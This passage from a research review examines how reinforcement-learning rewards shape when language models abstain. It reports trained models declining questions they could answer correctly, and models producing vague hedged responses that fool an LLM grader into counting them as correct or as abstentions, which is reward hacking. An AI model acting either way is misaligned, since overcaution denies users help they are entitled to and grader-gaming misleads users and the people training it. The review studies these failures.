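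### Declining questions the model can answer

By Zhang and colleagues' count, about 16% of the questions that the trained models declined were ones the originals had answered correctly. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, show how large the loss can be. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions people had typed into Google and tested it on others from the same collection:

| Training | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
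|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Correct-or-not reward | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Three-valued reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

The three-valued reward removed almost four-fifths of the errors. But with the same model and training data, the correct-or-not reward produced 21 more correct answers per 100 questions, so the model could have correctly answered many of the questions it declined.

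Gao and colleagues attribute this to what happens early in training. If seven of eight responses to a question are wrong and one is "I don't know", the abstention earns more than the group's average reward, so GRPO makes abstaining more likely. This happens even when the model has a small chance of answering correctly but doesn't in any of its eight tries. Groups containing only errors and abstentions dominated the part of training that affects abstention. In one setup the model soon abstained on every question, and learning stopped because every response earned the same reward.

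In *Abstention as an Action*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that training can make a model abstain on questions it can answer. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions, where answering everything would lose points on average. For 500 easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer those questions, the model still got 94% to 97% right.

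What the model learned from the hard questions had spread to other questions, since the median stayed at 1.000 when the hard questions' reward signal was switched off. Training also included the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model, but its effect weakens along with the reward signal as the probability of answering approaches zero. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so a developer watching it would see steady improvement. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model showed the same fall, then a partial recovery after more than 6,000 steps.

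In these experiments, the model's first word determined whether it abstained, and the training mixture was deliberately chosen to penalize answering every question. The results therefore show that the failure can happen, but not how often it does. Che and colleagues recommend keeping abstention out of training. The model would answer every question and learn to report its confidence, much as in Damani and colleagues' method, and a threshold for abstaining would be applied after training.

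Other researchers adjust the abstention reward instead. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a study of models that search for information, sets this reward higher for questions the model usually gets wrong and lowers it if the model starts refusing too much. KARL rewards an abstention only if none of the eight responses is correct, and starts with a phase that mostly encourages answering.

KARL's rule recovers correct answers, but it also encourages guessing. A model that is 30% sure will get at least one of eight independent tries right 94% of the time, and in those cases abstaining earns no more than an error. In the table, KARL has a better net score than the three-valued reward (26.0 to 23.4), but the three-valued reward scores better when the penalty for an error is above 1.5. KARL also scores higher on the paper's own reliability measure, but whether it has the better balance depends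 on how much an error matters.

### New subjects and new penalties

Training a model to abstain on one kind of question can make it too cautious on others. After the three-valued training, Llama's accuracy fell from 55.8% to 39.0% on biomedical questions and from 64.3% to 53.4% on a set of reasoning tasks, 28% of which it declined to answer. KARL kept accuracy within about two percentage points of the original model's on both.

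Models also struggle to adapt to a new penalty. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) put the threshold and the penalty in each training prompt, but its models hallucinated about as often regardless of the values in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* attributes this to GRPO's usual practice of dividing each reward's difference from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group.

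In a group of four wrong answers and four abstentions, a penalty of 1 gives rewards of −1 and 0, each 0.5 from the average. A penalty of 9 gives rewards of −9 and 0, each 4.5 from the average. Dividing these differences by the spread, which is also 0.5 or 4.5, gives −1 for wrong answers and +1 for abstentions in both cases, so both penalties train the model the same way. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that include correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these were rare.

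This may also be why Zhang and colleagues saw so little effect from changing the abstention reward. Raising it from −0.5 to 0.5 changed coverage by less than five points in eight of nine cases.

Removing the division and scaling down the largest penalties as training went on made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model respond to the target in its prompt. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. The share of its answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

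The training data covered maths problems and HotpotQA, and the ability to abstain carried over poorly to questions about obscure facts. On *SimpleQA Verified*, the model's answers fell short of the target accuracy by 38 points on average, and those of a 30-billion-parameter version by 37. Both models scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

### Vague answers that escape the penalty

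A three-valued reward needs a grader that can recognize an abstention. Gao and colleagues found that when one language model judged both abstention and correctness, training produced ambiguous responses. The grader could call such a response correct if it happened to contain the right answer, and otherwise treat it as an expression of uncertainty, with no penalty.

If a model is 30% sure, a response like this could earn 1 point 30% of the time and 0 otherwise, for an expected reward of 0.3. An honest "I don't know" would earn 0, and a plain answer has an expected reward of −0.4. The model would be rewarded as if errors carried no penalty, and the count of wrong answers would fall without the user being any better informed.

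Gao and colleagues stopped hedged responses from earning the point for a correct answer by first searching each response for phrases such as "I don't know". Any response with such a phrase counted as an abstention, and the language model graded only the others as right or wrong.

A response that counts as an abstention can still contain a wrong answer. In one example from Gao and colleagues, the question is what happens after farmers drive away the hawks that prey on their chickens. The correct answer is that mice and rats increase. One trained model responded that the chicken population would probably increase, "but I don't know the exact outcome". This counts as an abstention, although it gives the reader an answer. Gao and colleagues don't report how common these vague responses were, so anyone using such a reward should read a sample of the abstentions.

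### What this says about commercial models

These experiments support one part of the argument that scoring causes guessing. Ravikumar argues that a reward that gives nothing for abstaining selects against abstention throughout training. This happened in Gao and colleagues' runs, where the correct-or-not reward reduced Llama's abstentions from 6% to zero and a Qwen model's from 32.5% to zero. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* reports an earlier experiment in which three models were trained with either that reward or an error penalty. On a test that penalized errors, the penalty-trained version scored higher in all six comparisons.

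But more guessing didn't always mean more errors. Qwen's wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63.0%, while Llama's fell from 55.3% to 43.7% because it also became much better at answering. A developer could choose a correct-or-not reward for a good reason and see hallucinations fall, without noticing that the model had stopped abstaining.

The models in these studies have at most 30 billion parameters, and each was trained for a narrow set of tasks with one simple reward. Commercial chatbots go through many more stages of training, and their developers rarely publish the rewards. GPT-5-mini abstains often, so such training doesn't have to produce a model that always answers.

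None of the experiments tests the indirect route either, in which developers keep whichever version of a model scores best on benchmarks. A company could test this with versions it already has by picking the one with the highest accuracy and the one with the best score when errors are penalized, then comparing how often the two guess.
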